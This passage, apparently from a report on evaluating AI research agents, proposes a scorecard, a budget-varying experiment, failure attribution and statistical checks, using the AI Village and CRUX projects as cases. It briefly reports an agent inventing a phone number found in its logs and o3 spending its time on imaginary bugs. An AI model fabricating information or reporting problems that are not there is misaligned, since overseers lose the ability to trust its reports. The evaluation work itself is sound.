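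Reading the logs is also slow and never complete. A long project can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, and CRUX found the invented phone number only in a later round of review. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent over 100 hours on the logs of the two six-day research projects, which the original researchers also graded.

### A proposed scorecard

The scorecard below is a proposed set of simple measures that would make such projects easier to compare. Published studies already use most of them, but nobody has tested them together. The last two columns apply the scorecard to the AI Village's human-subjects experiment and CRUX's Personas project.

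| Measure | Formula | AI Village, 2025 | CRUX Personas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource share | required resources the agent has ÷ required resources | 3 of 7 (43%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Shortfall | planned quantity ÷ obtained quantity | 126 ÷ 39 responses = 3.2 | 42 ÷ 5 hours of exploration = 8.4 |
| Design fidelity | planned elements present ÷ planned elements | 0 of 18 conditions (0%) | 1 of 3 methods explored (33%) |
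| Budget used | amount used ÷ amount available | 30 of 30 hours (100%) | just over a third of $3,000 |
| Forecast error | \|forecast − actual\| ÷ actual | no forecast on record | no forecast on record |
| Promptness | 1 − (D − E) ÷ (B − E) | 0 | does not apply |
| Human interventions | count, with the reason for each | at least 4 | 3 |

The resource share depends on how the evaluator lists the resources. For the Village's first plan, the seven resources are rooms, people to run the sessions, money for participants, ethics approval, survey software, a spreadsheet and a way to contact people. The agents had only the last three. The Personas agent had model credit, GPUs, a computer, internet access and open models to train. A high share can still mislead, because a study that lacks only its participants can't go ahead. The evaluator should therefore name whatever is missing.

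Design fidelity should include only the elements that the question depends on. If the Village's evaluator had also counted the survey form and the final report, the agents would have scored above zero for a study that compared nothing. The evaluator should also measure fidelity against the last plan the agent announced before collecting data. Otherwise an agent that sensibly cut 18 conditions to two, and said so, would score only 11%.

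Lin and colleagues calculate forecast error from the midpoint when the agent gives a range. If an agent forecasts four to eight hours and takes 12, the error is |6 − 12| ÷ 12, or 50%. This formula is lenient toward low forecasts because their error can't exceed 100%, while the error of a high forecast has no upper limit. *AgentTime*'s deviation factor treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Neither measure can be applied to the two projects in the table, because their published accounts give targets and plans but no forecasts. To use either one, an evaluator has to ask for a forecast before work starts.

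Promptness measures how soon an agent reports that its plan can't work. It equals 1 − (D − E)/(B − E), where B is the whole budget, E is the amount spent when the evidence first showed that the plan was infeasible, and D is the amount spent when the agent said so. If the evidence first shows this at hour 20 of a 100-hour budget and the agent reports it at hour 40, its promptness is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. An agent that never reports it gets 0. The Village's first plan was impossible from the start, and the organisers had to stop it. The measure doesn't apply to the Personas project, since nothing showed that its question was unanswerable within the budget.

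With many runs, an evaluator also needs to count false alarms, since an agent could score perfectly on promptness by calling every plan impossible. Lin and colleagues combine the share of "impossible" answers that were right (P) with the share of impossible cases that the agent recognised (R). Their score, 2PR ÷ (P + R), is high only if both are high. On the questions that needed several searches, three of the five models scored zero.

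The Village's four interventions are the three messages Tekofsky describes and the paid survey account. AI Digest also mentions an instruction to stop documenting bugs, which may have been one of those three messages. Of the three interventions in the CRUX project, only the request for a clearer rewrite was clearly a response to the agent's own failing.

Adding the measures into one total would hide the differences between the projects. The Village's agents used all their time, but o3 spent nearly all of its share on imaginary bugs. The Personas agent had everything it needed but abandoned most of its planned exploration. The two shortfalls also aren't comparable, since one is measured in people and the other in hours.

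### An experiment that varies the budget

A plan can fit its budget by coincidence. An agent may propose 100 participants because many studies have about 100, and this will look like good scoping whenever the budget happens to cover it. A proposed test for this is to give an agent the same question with budgets of 1, 4 and 16 units, changing nothing else.

One example question is whether people find a privacy notice clearer as questions and answers than as paragraphs. Suppose each participant costs $3 and one unit is $75.

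| Budget | Participants | Smallest detectable difference if each person reads one version | If each person rates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | 25 | 1.1 standard deviations | 0.56 |
| $300 | 100 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| $1,200 | 400 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The last column again assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two ratings. Quadrupling the budget only halves the smallest detectable difference, so an agent with $75 should change the design as well as the sample. If all 25 people rate both versions, the study can detect the same difference as one with 100 people who each rate one. With $1,200, the agent could afford a third version of the notice, or a test of whether people understood it.

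The agent would write each plan in a fresh session, so that it couldn't adapt the plan it wrote for the previous budget. Two experts would score each plan without knowing which model wrote it. They would check whether the required resources were available, whether the costs fitted the budget, and whether the study could answer the question. After the scoring, a fresh copy of the same model and a different model would each carry out the plan with the same tools and money.

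*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) also separates planning from execution, interpreting low plan scores as a planning weakness and high plan scores with poor results as a sign of trouble in execution. Varying the budget would test whether the agent adapts its plans to the resources it has. Giving the same plan to a second model would help distinguish a plan that one model can't carry out from one that nobody can.

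| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The plans hardly change with the budget | The agent proposes a standard study whatever its means |
| The plan for the smallest budget loses the comparison | The agent can't scale a study down |
| The plan for the largest budget leaves most of it unspent | The agent plans too small, or more money wouldn't help |
| The experts approve the plan, but only the other model succeeds | The planning model is weak at execution |
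| The experts approve the plan, but only the planning model succeeds | The plan relies on that model's abilities, or leaves out details that only it fills in correctly |
| The experts approve the plan, but both models fail | The experts missed a fault, or neither model has the skill |
| The experts reject the plan, but a model succeeds | The model repaired the plan, or the experts were too strict |

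A plan can be good even if only the model that wrote it can carry it out. When GPT-5 implemented Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for improving a model's reasoning, the completion rate was half of Sonnet's own. Scoping means fitting a project to whoever will do it, so the planning agent should know in advance who that is.

In the main test, the models should have to follow the approved plan, because otherwise a strong model could fix a bad plan without anyone noticing. Revising a plan is part of good research, however, so a second set of runs could let the models change the plan as long as they recorded each change.

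The experiment would be affordable for a research group. Two models that each plan and execute give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and running each combination five times makes 60 runs. If every run spent its whole budget, the participants would cost $31,500 in total. Simulated participants would be cheaper, but the experiment couldn't test recruitment, which was one of the Village's main problems.

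### Assigning failures to planning, execution or checking

Researchers can also trace each failure in a finished project to its source. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for programming in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*. They gave agents the requirements of 50 recent Python packages and asked them to write each package from scratch. The best combination of model and workflow met 53.5% of the requirements.

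They then randomly sampled 1,000 unmet requirements from the Gemini 2.5 Pro runs. A model suggested a cause for each one, and people refined the labels.

| Stage | Cause | Share of unmet requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (55.8%) | Overlooked the requirement | 27.9% |
| | Misunderstood it | 22.2% |
| | Chose an unsuitable overall design | 5.6% |
| Execution (38.6%) | Relied on another feature that had failed | 21.0% |
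| | Handled only the simplest cases | 12.5% |
| | Couldn't solve a technical problem | 3.2% |
| | Forgot information or planned work | 1.9% |
| Checking (5.7%) | Wrote tests too weak to reveal the fault | 5.7% |

The agents received a fixed list of requirements, and most of the planning failures came from overlooking or misunderstanding an item on it, so the 55.8% figure does not measure bad scoping. The study also counts requirements, so one early mistake can be counted many times, as when a feature fails because it relies on another feature. Leaving out these dependent failures raises planning's share to about 71%, though some of them may have originated in planning too.

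Adding a planning step can make results worse. When Zeng and colleagues added an agent that wrote a design before the programming began, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32.8% of the requirements, compared with 53.5% without the design agent. They suggest that the programming agent relied on the design more than on the original requirements, and so repeated the design's mistakes.

The stage a rater assigns to a failure also depends on which step the rater is looking for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the step where an error began from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The Village's missing conditions could belong to any of the three stages. Tekofsky traces them to when the agents scaled down their plan, which would make this a scoping failure. Another rater might blame execution, because Claude Opus 4.1 built a survey with no rule for assigning people to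 conditions. A third might blame checking, because three agents tested the survey and none noticed the omission.

Studies also divide the stages differently. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on groups of agents, describes one scheme that uses planning, execution and response generation, and another that uses reasoning, system execution, and planning or coordination. Percentages from different schemes therefore aren't directly comparable.

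To test whether the labels are reliable, at least two people should label the same failures without consulting each other. Simple agreement can look impressive by chance. If two raters guessed at random in the proportions that Zeng and colleagues found, they would still agree 46% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the raters agree on 80% of the failures and chance agreement is 46%, kappa is 0.34 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

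Published figures for agreement between annotators vary widely. In *AgentRx* (2026), three people labelled 30 runs independently, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.89. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports an initial kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and differing interpretations of the categories. A separate check of its stage labels gave 0.69 for failures reported on GitHub and 0.61 for failures described in the literature. Zeng and colleagues report agreement of 78% to 88% between experts, but only on whether an agent had met a requirement. They don't report agreement on the stages, so the precision of 55.8% is misleading.

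Raters can improve their agreement by discussing a first batch of failures and rewriting unclear definitions. They should then measure kappa on new failures, since they already know one another's answers for the first batch.

### Drawing conclusions from a few runs

The original researchers rejected both of CRUX's papers, but two failures are compatible with a fairly high success rate. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance of two failures in a row is (1 − p)². Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result doesn't rule out at the usual standard, known as a one-sided 95% upper bound:

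p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

An agent that wrote an acceptable paper 78% of the time would fail both attempts in about one of every 20 two-attempt tests. After n failures and no successes, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 26% after ten failures and falls below 10% only after 29. With $3,000 for each attempt, 29 attempts could cost $87,000 in model use alone. At CRUX's pace of about 50 hours per paper, analysing the logs would take about 1,450 hours.

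A single success is equally weak evidence of reliability. CRUX's agent published its app on the first real attempt, which rules out only success rates below 5%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally difficult. Ten runs on one question may all fail for the same reason, so one run on each of ten questions is more informative. The logs can provide better evidence than the success count. For example, they show that the Personas agent abandoned its exploration plan, though not how often agents do this.

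Leaving money unspent is a fault only if spending it would have helped. Kirgis and colleagues think that more time would have produced "a longer paper with the same central limitations". An evaluator can test whether more spending would help by saving the agent's work when it stops and continuing from that point with the remaining budget. If several continuations bring no improvement, the agent was probably right to stop, or at least couldn't have used the money well. CRUX's one-day extension was a small test of this kind, and it rescued neither paper. This doesn't show that the projects couldn't be rescued, because a fresh agent or a person might have used the extra day better.

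Graders who know that an AI wrote a paper, as CRUX's did, may judge it more harshly or more generously. Stephan Rabanser, a member of CRUX's core team, is also an author of the original TabPFN paper. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with papers that people wrote under the same time limit, and give them to experts who don't know which are which. When that isn't possible, criticisms that anyone can check deserve the most weight. For example, the agent's Personas paper cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the original, and had no graphs of its results in the main text.

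Faults in the scaffold can easily be mistaken for faults in the model. An agent that loses its context in a forced restart, as both CRUX agents did, may seem forgetful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an automatic text search of 184 run records for scaffold faults, which doesn't depend on human raters. An evaluator could run a similar search before labelling any failures, then repeat part of the project in another scaffold. The repeat should use the same model, which CRUX's rerun did not, to separate the scaffold's effects from the model's.
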